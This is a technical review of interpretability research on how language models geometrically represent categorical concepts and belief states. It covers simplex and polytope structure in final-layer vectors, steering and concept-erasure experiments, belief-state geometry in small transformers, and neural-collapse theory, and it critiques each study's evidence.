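If the mean of 100 words is at a distance of 10 from the centre, its squared length is 100. Chance accounts for about 20 of this, so held-out words should project at about 0.8. For a random group, chance accounts for all of the squared length, so held-out words project at 0. The size of a simplex therefore carries information about meaning if we compare it with those of random groups with the same number of words.

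Projecting held-out words on their own group's vector is still an incomplete test, because random tokens are too easy a comparison. The critics' nonsense lists consist of everyday English nouns, and the mean of any hundred English nouns probably contains a component that English nouns share. Held-out words from a nonsense list could therefore project well above 0, even though the words have no more specific meaning in common.

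Counting how many held-out words fall nearest to their own category's vertex would avoid this problem. With the critics' five nonsense categories, about one in five would do so by chance. A substantially higher proportion would have to come from something that the words in a category share with each other but not with words in the other categories.

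## Does moving the final-layer state between vertices change the output?

A category can have well-separated vertices and still have no effect on what a model writes. An observer may be able to read the category from the vectors, but that doesn't show that moving the context vector from one vertex towards another changes the next word. Even if this movement does change the next word, the network itself may choose between mammals, birds and fish in some other way.

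In Qwen3 14B, Sakata and colleagues could read an organism's parent category correctly 80% of the time, but swapping one parent's direction for another's made the new parent more likely than the old in only 12% of cases.

### Adding a contrast vector in Gemma-2B

Besides the WordNet tests, which only read representations, Park and colleagues ran one steering experiment, on Gemma-2B. For each of three pairs of synsets, they subtracted one vertex from the other, scaled the difference to length one and added it to the context vector. This should change the odds between the two synsets' words but not the odds between two subcategories of one synset. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds over all pairs of words.

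| Contrast added | Change in its own log-odds | Contrast within one side | Change in that log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

As the theory predicts, the odds of a typical animal word over a typical plant word grow by a factor of about 170, while the average log-odds between reptiles and mammals barely change.

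However, the experiment doesn't depend on any text. As in the proof about animal tokens, adding a vector u changes the log-odds of y₁ over y₀ by

u·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

Park and colleagues point out that this change is the same for every context, so the log-odds of "dog" over "rose" change by the same amount after "I have a pet" as after "The capital of France is". One could compute the whole table from the vocabulary without running the model. Its second column is the average distance between the two word lists along u, which repeats the finding that the vectors separate the lists.

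This test also repeats the earlier one in a weaker form, because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from all the words and then measured the changes on the same words. Even random lists of words would do well on it. The estimated vertices resemble the means of their words' vectors, so suppose each vertex is that mean. The means of two lists of n random whitened vectors are about √(2d/n) apart. With 100 words per list and 2,048 dimensions, the change would be about 6.4, which is more than the value for plant⇒animal. Two subcategories drawn from the same random list would differ by about 0 on average, so random lists would reproduce both columns.

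The measured changes are probably not all due to chance. Every synset has at least 50 words, so random lists could produce a change of at most about 9, and the scientist⇒contestant change is well above that. Chance would explain the whole plant⇒animal change only if the lists had about 156 words each, and the animal list is probably longer. Still, the earlier WordNet test is better evidence of separation than this table because it split the words into training and held-out sets.

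The standard deviations are more of a problem for the theory. The definition requires the odds between every mammal and every reptile to stay fixed, not just their average. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds within a typical pair change by a factor of about 3.4, up or down. In whitened coordinates, the difference between two random vocabulary tokens along any unit vector has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. Mammal and reptile words therefore differ along the plant⇒animal vector only slightly less than random tokens do. The shifts are small only compared with the change between plants and animals.

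### From log-odds to probabilities

Even a large change in log-odds may not change the output. If all animal words together have a probability of one in a million after "The capital of France is", multiplying their odds by 170 still leaves their probability below one in a thousand. The effect on the probabilities depends on which words were already likely in that context.

Park and colleagues (2026) account for this by steering Gemma-3-4B on passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and measuring how the rest of the distribution changes. After "He is my", for example, a male⇒female vector should move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. They check whether the total probability of the paired words stays constant, how far the distribution over pairs and unpaired words moves, and whether its ranking changes.

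They compare ordinary addition, which adds the probe to the context vector, with a method they call dual steering. Dual steering adds the probe to the average unembedding vector, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and then finds a context vector that produces the new average. They prove that, among all context vectors with a given probe reading, this one keeps the output distribution closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For English⇒French, both methods raised the probability of French, but dual steering disturbed the other probabilities less on all three measures. Ordinary addition sometimes preserved the total for the paired words, mainly when the steering vector was a difference between average context vectors.

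These results come from real contexts and concern probabilities, so they are better evidence about steering than the table for Gemma-2B. But the concepts still have only two values, and both papers move the state along a line, so their results can't show whether three or more vertices behave as a polytope.

### A test with three values

Testing the triangle would mean checking the condition from the simplex proof, that some vector raises the probability of one value without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the other two. Park and colleagues don't report measuring this.

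To test this, one could estimate the vertices for mammal, bird and fish from 70% of the words, then choose a direction in the plane of the triangle that raises the average fish logit and changes the average mammal and bird logits equally. One could then move the context vector along this direction in steps, using prompts that an animal could plausibly complete, such as "On the beach the children found a". The measurements, taken on the held-out words, would be the total probability of fish, the ratio of mammal to bird probability, and the total probability of all three classes. Triangles built from random word lists of the same sizes would provide a baseline.

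On real prompts, this test would be much harder to pass than a comparison of average logits. If "dog" has nearly all the mammal probability and "eagle" nearly all the bird probability, the ratio between the classes depends on how the logits of those two words change. With a scatter like that in the table, the ratio could easily change by a factor of three even if the average mammal and bird logits changed equally. When the probability is spread over many words, the individual changes would largely cancel.

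Dual steering could also be extended to this case, because the mathematics allows several linear conditions at once. If good probes exist, one could try to make fish more likely and keep the log-odds of mammals over birds fixed, while otherwise changing the output distribution as little as possible.

Passing the test would show that the triangle can be used to control the output, but not that the network itself uses it. In the earlier four-dimensional example, "dog" and "cat" shared the mammal vertex and differed only in the fourth coordinate. A network could favour "dog" over "eagle" by moving the context vector towards the mammal vertex or along the fourth coordinate, which has nothing to do with the class. One could test which it does by removing the part of the context vector that lies in the plane of the triangle and checking whether the model still favours the right class.

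### Erasing a concept with many values

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) developed a general method for this kind of removal. They label each network state with one of k classes, such as the part of speech of the current word, and compute the average state for each class. They prove that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess, under any of the usual convex measures of error, if and only if all the class averages are equal.

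The class averages are the corners of a polytope, and erasing the concept means shrinking this polytope to a point. Since k class averages span at most k − 1 dimensions, the edit removes at most k − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues whiten the states, remove the dimensions that contain the differences between class averages, and then undo the whitening, so that the edit disturbs other information as little as possible. The whitening uses the covariance of the states rather than the unembedding vectors, and the corners are averages over running text instead of word lists.

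Belrose and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, with 18 parts of speech. The edit removed 17 dimensions. An earlier method, which removes directions in repeated rounds, removed 360 and still left some of the information behind. They then erased the concept from one layer at a time and let the later layers run on the edited states. This did little harm to predictions before layer 8 and the most in layer 11, close to the output. Linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to read isn't necessarily where it matters most to the prediction.

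They then erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several models that predict the next token. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The random edits removed subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The last column gives the error from guessing based only on the tokens' overall frequencies.

| Model | No edit | Random edit | Parts of speech erased | Frequencies only |
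|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |

This is good evidence that the network uses a concept with many values. A handful of dimensions matters far more than the same number chosen at random, and the network's later computation depends on them. The size of the effect is less reliable. After the edit, Pythia-6.9B did worse than guessing from frequencies. Losing only information about grammar shouldn't cause that, so the edit must have damaged something else as well. A different erasure method raised LLaMA-7B's error to 3.24, so the measured importance of a concept also depends on how it is removed.

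The experiment doesn't test whether the averages form a simplex. Erasure would collapse the 18 averages to a single point however they were arranged, even if they all lay in a plane. Part of speech is also an unusually broad concept on which nearly every prediction depends, and Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower ones. Erasing {mammal, bird, fish} would remove only two dimensions, and researchers could then check whether the model still predicted the right class of animal.

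If it did, the model might still have used those dimensions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that ranking can distinguish classes with equal averages. Suppose mammals score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, while birds always score 0. Both averages are 0, but a random mammal outscores a random bird 90% of the time. Later layers are nonlinear, so they could use such differences.

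### Steering among several classes

Some steering methods handle more than two classes without using vertices. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) changes the logits directly, using a table that scores every token for each class. When the method steered towards one class, words typical of that class became more common, while words typical of the others stayed at or below their usual share. This rules out a general boost to all the distinctive vocabulary. But some decline elsewhere is expected, because the total probability is fixed. The test also doesn't show whether the other classes kept their proportions to one another.

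*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) trains a small nonlinear network to classify a model's internal states into several classes. It then adjusts the states step by step to raise the classifier's scores for the wanted classes and lower those for the unwanted ones. The direction of each step depends on the current state, so the method has no fixed point for each class. It also aims to push the unwanted classes down, whereas the simplex test requires their ratios to stay the same.

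The experiments by Sakata and colleagues are closer to the polytope theory, because each parent category has a fixed direction. They edit the states in every layer. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, they changed the country of a place to another in the same region, for example moving Tokyo from Japan to China. The new country overtook the old one 42% of the time, and the correct region and continent each stayed on top 85% of the time. The 85% is weak evidence by itself that the edit targets only the country, because an edit with little effect would also leave the region and continent unchanged. Directions made by averaging the states of each country's places preserved the region and continent 87% of the time, but changed the country only 29% of the time.

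They also ranked the new parent among all the possible answers, which is their closest measure of how an edit affects the values it isn't supposed to change. The new parent ranked first in 1% of cases before the edit and 31% after. It overtook the old parent in 56% of cases, so in roughly a quarter of all cases the new parent became more likely than the old one but some third value was more likely than either.

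## Are there simplices inside the network whose interior points encode mixtures?

Park and colleagues can define their vertices only in the final layer, where the unembedding vectors apply, and they leave the geometry of the inner layers open. A model that tracks a categorical variable while reading would have to do so in those inner layers, often before the text determines the variable's value. Several researchers have therefore looked there for simplices in which a point between the vertices encodes a mixture of possible values.

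### Scores and probabilities

The vertices of the triangle for {mammal, bird, fish} shift logits, and the theory gives no meaning to the points between them. In the earlier example with "dog", "eagle" and "trout", the probability of "eagle" at the bird vertex was only 0.58 because the vectors had length 1. If they had length 3, it would be 0.9998.

The coordinates of interior points would still not be probabilities. The point with coordinates (0.6, 0.4, 0) has logits of 5.4, 3.6 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.85 for "dog", 0.14 for "eagle" and 0.004 for "trout".

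In a belief simplex, each corner represents certainty that a hidden variable has a particular value, and the coordinates of an interior point are the probabilities of the possible values. The point halfway between the mammal and bird corners represents a 50% probability of each.

The two kinds of simplex also imply different outputs for a halfway point. Averaging two context vectors averages their logits, so the odds between any two words become the geometric mean of the original odds. Suppose "dog" and "eagle" are the only possible words, and "dog" has a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.001 in another. The point halfway between the two context vectors gives "dog" a probability of about 0.09. But someone who thinks the two contexts are equally likely should average the probabilities, which gives 0.45.

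### Beliefs about a hidden process

The main evidence for belief simplices comes from *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step.

The main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

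An ideal observer knows these numbers but sees only the tokens. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After each token, the observer adjusts the probabilities for a possible move between hidden states, multiplies each state's probability by the probability that the state would emit that token, and rescales the results so they add up to one. This gives the following beliefs.

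| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Each row is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal because the same three updates apply repeatedly. A corner represents certainty about the hidden state but not about the next token. An observer who is sure of state 1 gives A a probability of only 0.77.

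The transformer had four layers and states with 64 coordinates. Shai and colleagues recorded the final-layer state a for every possible input, calculated the correct belief b, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that made

b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. The map reproduced the fractal in detail, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It worked nearly as well when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every state to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually during training.

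The shuffled test rules out the effect that produced triangles from meaningless groups of words. Those groups had only about a hundred words each, in 2,048 dimensions. Here there are 59,049 sequences of ten tokens, and a map from 64 coordinates can't match them all to arbitrary points.

The recovered triangle has equal sides because the regression's targets are probability vectors, and the corners of the probability simplex are always equally far apart. In the network's own coordinates, the same triangle could be long and thin.

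A second process shows why beliefs can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. It emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit helps determine the third. This process has five hidden states and 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token.

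Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs from the states of all the layers joined into one long vector, but not from the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), and distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). A simplex in the final layer can therefore miss distinctions that the network keeps in other layers.

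This result is less certain than the one for Mess3. The joined vector has at least 256 coordinates, and only 2,046 binary sequences have ten tokens or fewer, so the regression can overfit much more easily. The shuffled and held-out controls were for Mess3.

### Reading the beliefs and moving them

Shai and colleagues say they didn't test whether the transformer uses the beliefs for Bayesian updating. Being able to read beliefs from a network also doesn't always show that training put them there.

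In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. In the easiest process, where the tokens were most informative about the hidden state, a regression recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.93 on new sequences. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recovered and correct beliefs, which is 0 for a perfect match.

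| Beliefs recovered from | Easiest process | Intermediate process |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| The last four tokens | 0.027 | 0.011 |

The beliefs depend mostly on the last few tokens, and a transformer with random weights passes enough information about those tokens to its later layers for a regression to estimate the beliefs. In the network that Shai and colleagues studied, the regression's error fell during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain their result.

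In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether the triangle affects the output of the same Mess3 network. They changed the final state so that the belief predicted by the regression moved from near one corner of the triangle to another point in it. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with the correct ones for the new belief.

They did this for three sets of directions. The first came from ordinary regression, as in the original study. The second came from ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and the third from a search for the directions that changed the output most accurately. The table gives mean squared errors.

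| Directions from | Reading the beliefs | Output after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the beliefs almost perfectly, but moving along the directions it found had virtually no effect on the output. Ridge regression was less accurate, but moving along its directions changed the output roughly as it should. Testing on held-out data wouldn't have revealed the problem, because ordinary regression was also about ten times more accurate than ridge regression on new sequences.

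The explanation is in the regression weights. Along each principal direction of the data, ordinary regression sets the weight to the covariance with the belief divided by the variance, so a direction with almost no variance can get a very large weight. In this network, 91.5% of the squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, which may be little more than rounding error. A tiny step along such a direction changes the reading completely but leaves the output unchanged. Ridge regression adds a constant to the denominator, which keeps these weights small.

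The softmax is another reason to expect accurate reading to conflict with effective steering. With three tokens, only two directions of the normalised final state can affect the output, and the log-odds between tokens are linear along them, whereas the correct probabilities are linear in the beliefs. For example, halfway between the corners for states 1 and 2, the correct probability of C is 0.11, but the midpoint of the straight line between those corners' final states gives 0.16. A triangle in the two effective directions can therefore match the beliefs only approximately, and a regression that reads them exactly must also use directions that don't affect the output. This fits the finding that the triangles from ridge regression and the direct search were visibly distorted.

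Emneby and colleagues make a good case that the output depends on something close to a belief triangle. But they intervened at the end of the network, after all the updating was done. A network that computed the right probabilities in a different way would also need a final state that produces those probabilities.

The same gap between reading and steering appeared inside Llama-2-7B, at layer 8, for the birth years of famous people. Moving the state along the direction found by ordinary regression did not reduce the error, while using the direction from ridge regression roughly halved it. But a birth year is a single number, so this experiment did not test for simplices in a large model.

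### A search in Gemma-2-9B

Ordinary text has no known list of hidden states, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs and fit a regression to them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) avoids this problem by studying only numerical settings, where it finds that a language model's predictions lie on curved surfaces.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for simplices without knowing the hidden states in advance. The search used a published sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, about halfway through the network. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, each with its own direction in the space of internal states.

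Levinson grouped features whose directions lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 groups and once into 768. For each promising group, Levinson found every token in a sample of web text where at least one of the group's features was active, and took the part of the model's state at that token that came from those features. Levinson then used a neural network called AANet to fit simplices with two to seven corners to these points. AANet learns where to place the corners and expresses each point as a mixture of them. Levinson selected 13 groups in which the fit stopped improving much after three or four corners. Eleven had three corners and two had four.

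In a test on a small transformer trained on a mixture of five hidden processes, the method recovered a separate group of features for each process. The groups predicted the correct beliefs with R² values from 0.31 to 0.89.

For comparison, Levinson also divided Gemma's features into random groups with the same distribution of sizes, and only three of these groups passed the geometric selection. The difference between the real and random groups is weak evidence for simplices, because only the real groups came from a procedure designed to find features that share a small subspace.

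A triangle can also appear when features are just active in different kinds of text. If one is active in legal text, another in recipes and a third in computer code, a fitted triangle may have a corner for each, even though the model never represents a mixture. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. To detect it, Levinson chose the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most and predicted each token's log-probability from the position in the simplex. If the simplex encodes a mixture, these predictions should be better than those from any single feature in the group. Levinson ran the test separately on points near the corners and points in the interior.

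Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version, and none of the null groups did. The table lists those five. The first part of each name is the number of groups in that run. The steering scores come from a later test.

| Group | Near the corners | In the interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Passed | Passed | Not eligible |
| 512_229 | Passed | Passed | Not eligible |
| 512_471 | Failed | Passed | Not eligible |
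| 512_504 | Failed | Passed | Not eligible |
| 768_596 | Passed | Failed | 0.419 |
| Three null groups | Failed | Failed | 0.150 to 0.358 |

Some of the differences are large. In the interior of 512_504, position in the simplex had an average R² of 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the best single feature. The p-values are extremely small, but they come from comparing 50 tokens across the same passages, so the 50 tests aren't independent.

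Five passes among the real groups and none among the null groups is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 groups, all three null groups would have failed 29% of the time. The null groups also faced a harder test, because they contained 17, 47 and 51 features, while the real ones had between 4 and 26, and it is harder to beat the best of 51 features than the best of six.

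A more basic problem is that the test compares a position in a triangle, which consists of two free numbers, with a single feature, which provides only one. Two unrelated features, such as formality and tense, could therefore pass together without being part of any mixture. Comparing the position with the best pair of features would be fairer.

The test also predicts log-probabilities as a linear function of the position, which is how a simplex of logits behaves. If the corners were hidden states and the position a belief, the probabilities themselves should be linear in the position. Fitting both versions to the same data could help distinguish the two kinds of simplex.

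### Steering one of the candidates

Levinson then tried to steer the model towards particular corners. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the text found near each corner, and Levinson tested whether another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, could recognise new examples from those descriptions. Five groups, including all four that had passed the interior test, had too few recognisable corners to be eligible for steering.

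For the remaining eight, Levinson added a vector pointing towards the chosen corner, generated a continuation and asked Qwen whether it matched the description. Levinson tried three strengths and three ways of sustaining the change, and published the score for the combination that worked best.

The group 768_596 had the highest score, 0.419, but one of the null groups reached 0.358, higher than the other seven real groups. 768_596 stands out because it was also the only eligible group that passed the prediction test. If the steering scores were unrelated to that test, it would have had about a 1 in 11 chance of ranking first among the 11 scored groups.

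Its corners seem to correspond to grammatical person, with third-person text at one, first-person text at another, and instructions addressed to "you" at the third. The automatic descriptions of the three dominant features fit this pattern less neatly, referring to programming terms, charities and conversational phrases respectively. Each of these features accounts for at least 97% of the group's activity at its corner, as one would expect if each simply covered a separate region.

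The "you" corner is also doubtful. Qwen could hardly recognise text from this corner, although 8,258 of the 10,536 examples near any corner were near this one. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex and suggests that it represents a common default. Steering worked between the first-person and third-person corners, with success rates of 67% in one direction and 43% in the other. But this steering moves along one side of the triangle, which is a simplex with two corners, and Levinson had excluded those from the search because they are no different from a linear feature.

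In the interior, where mixtures should matter most, the simplex of 768_596 had an average R² of about zero, compared with 0.09 for the best single feature. So 768_596, the only group with causal support, behaves like a line between two poles. The best evidence for an informative interior comes from 512_181 and 512_504, but nobody knows what their corners mean or whether moving between them has any effect. Levinson presents the results as preliminary and says they don't prove the model tracks beliefs.

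### Planting a hidden variable in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a variable to the training data instead of searching for an unknown one. The teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents. At every token, Jerpelea steered it along one of eight feature directions, chosen to be nearly perpendicular and unrelated in meaning.

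The hidden variable had eight states, one for each direction, arranged in a ring. At each token, it kept its state with probability 0.95 or moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so it stayed in a state for about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea knew this rule and could compute the teacher's word probabilities under each direction, and so could calculate the exact belief at every token.

Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer, the student, from scratch on this text alone. A control student learned from text steered along the same eight directions, but with jumps to any other state instead of only to neighbours.

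On new documents, a ridge regression recovered the beliefs from the student's best layer with an R² of 0.49. The state it rated most probable was the true one 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal observer. For the control student, which had never seen the ring, the R² was 0.41 and the accuracy 52%, so most of what the regression recovered came from recognising which words each direction favours.

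The remaining difference probably comes from learning which moves are possible. The two students performed almost identically before the first change of state in a document, when knowing the possible moves can't help. This is good evidence that the student combines the words it sees with the rule for how the hidden variable changes. The beliefs are still much harder to read than in the Mess3 network.

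Jerpelea also distinguishes a belief, which is a probability for each of the eight states, from the geometry of the concept, which is how the states themselves are arranged. Jerpelea measured this arrangement by averaging the student's internal states over all tokens written under each direction. A network could represent beliefs perfectly with these eight averages in almost any arrangement.

In a two-dimensional plot, the averages appeared in the order of the ring, but this could happen even if the student did not arrange the states in a ring. Just after a change of state, the student's activations still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, so each average shifts towards those of its neighbours. When Jerpelea removed this effect by using only tokens from before the first change in each document, the ring disappeared from the plot.

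It was still present in other directions. Jerpelea looked for the plane in which the averages for the eight states came closest to forming a circle in the right order. The circle explained 38% of the variance between the averages in layer 11. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true one fitted best. The true order did not fit unusually well for the control student or for another student trained on unsteered text.

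The effect is clear but modest. The circle explains 38% of the variance, compared with an average of 29% over all 2,520 orders. That average is the same for any set of eight points, because eight centred points vary in at most seven dimensions and a circle uses two of them. If the ring were the whole structure, the eight averages would lie in a plane and form an octagon, which isn't a simplex. With the other 62% of the variance unexplained by the circle, they can still form a seven-dimensional simplex in which neighbouring states tend to be closer together. The order in which a variable's values follow one another may therefore influence the lengths of the simplex's edges.

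Jerpelea describes the evidence for this geometry as correlational because the study included no interventions. The evidence shows that a transformer trained on fairly natural text can learn a hidden variable and the relations between its values. It does not establish whether the network uses the resulting shape in its calculations, or whether models trained on ordinary text do the same for variables that nobody planted.

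The planted variable would make a direct test possible. Researchers could move the student's internal state halfway between two of the eight averages and check whether its next-word probabilities are close to the arithmetic mean of the two states' probabilities, as a belief simplex requires, or to their geometric mean. If the move also changed the predictions for later words as Bayes' rule prescribes, that would be evidence that the network updates its beliefs using this geometry.

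## Why would training on text produce these shapes?

A theory of training has to explain why the words of a category share a component that extends to held-out words, and why sibling categories in Gemma-2B have clearly positive cosines. It should also predict how long the sides of the simplex are. It doesn't have to explain why mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, because almost any small set of vectors in a high-dimensional space forms a simplex. Researchers have proposed explanations based on classification, word statistics and a shortage of dimensions, and these explanations predict different lengths and angles.

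### Neural collapse

The best-known example of training that produces a simplex comes from image classifiers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of network on seven standard datasets, with the same number of images in every class. They kept training long after the networks could classify nearly every training image correctly.

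The final-layer vectors for the images in each class converged to their class mean. The class means approached equal lengths and equal angles when measured from the average of all the image vectors, forming the corners of a regular simplex. The classifier's weight vectors, which correspond to a language model's unembedding vectors, converged to the same simplex up to scale. Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse.

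The angle follows from symmetry. Suppose k vectors of length one add up to zero, and any two of them have the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is k + k(k − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives

c = −1/(k − 1).

The average cosine between pairs of k unit vectors can't be lower than −1/(k − 1), because the squared length of the vectors' sum can't be negative. For k = 4, this minimum is −1/3, which is the cosine of about 109 degrees, the angle between two corners of a regular tetrahedron seen from its centre.

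Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A margin is the correct class's logit minus another class's logit. The loss keeps falling as the margins grow, even after the network classifies every image correctly. Longer vectors would increase all the margins, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the vectors' length. The loss then depends on how the vectors are arranged.

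Suppose there are four classes and the correct class has a logit of 3. If the vectors point to the corners of a square, the other logits are 0, 0 and −3, and the loss is log(1 + 2e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or 0.097. If they point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, the other logits are all −1, and the loss is log(1 + 3e⁻⁴), or 0.053. The average margin is 4 in both cases, but the square has a higher loss because the two nearby classes raise it more than the distant one lowers it. When the classes are balanced, mistakes on each class count equally, so unequal sides have no advantage. Differences between images of the same class add length without adding margin, which is why each class shrinks to a point.

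### How predicting the next token differs

A language model is also a classifier, but its classes are tokens, and nothing in its training data labels a word as a mammal. If neural collapse were complete, all tokens would be equally far apart, so "dog" would be no closer to "cat" than to "car". Held-out words would then project near 0 on their category's vector, but for most WordNet synsets they project near 1, so complete collapse can't explain the categories.

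Such a collapse is also impossible in practice. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions for neural collapse and find that language modelling violates all of them:

- The classes should outnumber the dimensions by at most one. Vocabularies are far larger than that.
- The classes should be equally common. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
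- Each input should have one correct answer. Over half the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three-quarters of those cases.
- Training should continue towards zero loss. Developers usually stop after a few passes through the data.

Wu and Papyan trained transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories. With larger models and longer training, the context vectors that preceded the same token clustered more tightly relative to the distances between clusters. The cluster means spread more evenly over a sphere, but did not align more closely with the unembedding vectors. Training therefore seems to push language models towards equal spacing, but only partially.

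*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) gives a reason some categories can't collapse. It derives a minimum spread for each category from how much the context helps predict the next token once that token's category is known. After "The farmer milked the", for example, "cow" is much more likely than "dog", although both are mammals. If every context where the next word is a mammal had the same vector, the model couldn't make this distinction.

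Unequal class frequencies also distort the simplex, and in severe cases the vectors of rare classes merge, which researchers call minority collapse. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) finds that collapse still occurs when there are too many classes for a simplex to fit in the available dimensions, but it produces other shapes. One is the orthoplex, which has two opposite corners on each axis, like an octahedron. A single small category such as {mammal, bird, fish} doesn't have this problem because its simplex needs only two dimensions.

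### Which words can follow the same contexts

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, extend the analysis to contexts with many valid continuations. They replace the single correct answer with a soft label, which gives each possible next word a probability based on how often it follows the context in the training text. They assume that the network can give each context any vector, and that these vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words in the vocabulary.

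A word that never follows a context in the training text has an observed probability of zero there. The softmax can approach zero only if the gap between this word's logit and those of the words that do follow the context grows without limit. Continued training therefore splits the logits into two parts. One settles at finite values and sets the odds among the words that follow the context. The other keeps growing and separates those words from the words that never do.

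The growing part eventually determines the directions of the vectors. It depends only on a table S, which has a 1 where a word has followed a context and a 0 elsewhere, so how often the word followed doesn't matter. Subtracting each column's average from S usually approximates the growing part well. Words that can follow the same contexts get similar vectors, and contexts that allow the same words converge to the same direction.

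Zhao and colleagues prove that the word vectors form a regular simplex when the data is perfectly symmetric, with one context for every possible set of k words. Ordinary neural collapse is the case k = 1.

The sides become unequal when the symmetry breaks. For a vocabulary of "dog", "cat", "eagle" and "trout", where each word has one context that only it can follow, the theory gives a regular tetrahedron with sides of √2, up to a common scale. If we add three contexts that both "dog" and "cat" can follow, the figure is still a simplex, but its sides are no longer equal. The sides dog–cat and eagle–trout remain √2, while the other four grow to √3, about 22% longer. "Eagle" and "trout" stay close, although no context allows both, because neither can follow the three new contexts.

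Small transformers matched these predictions. Zhao and colleagues trained one with four layers and a vocabulary of 104 words until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The cosines between its word vectors closely resembled the predicted ones, and verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" had similar vectors.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) applies the theory to categories. It uses sentences that give an attribute of an organism, such as living in water, and end with the organism's name. It breaks the centred table into patterns, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for. The first pattern separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer learned the distinctions in a similar order. It separated plants from animals by epoch 20 and learned finer attributes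 between epochs 40 and 200. For a simplified loss, the time needed to learn a pattern is inversely proportional to its strength.

In more varied text, single patterns often had no clear meaning. Categories such as past-tense verbs corresponded to combinations of plus and minus signs on five to seven patterns. Such combinations don't necessarily produce a simplex. Two signs are enough to distinguish four categories, whose centres could form a two-dimensional rectangle, but a simplex with four corners needs three dimensions.

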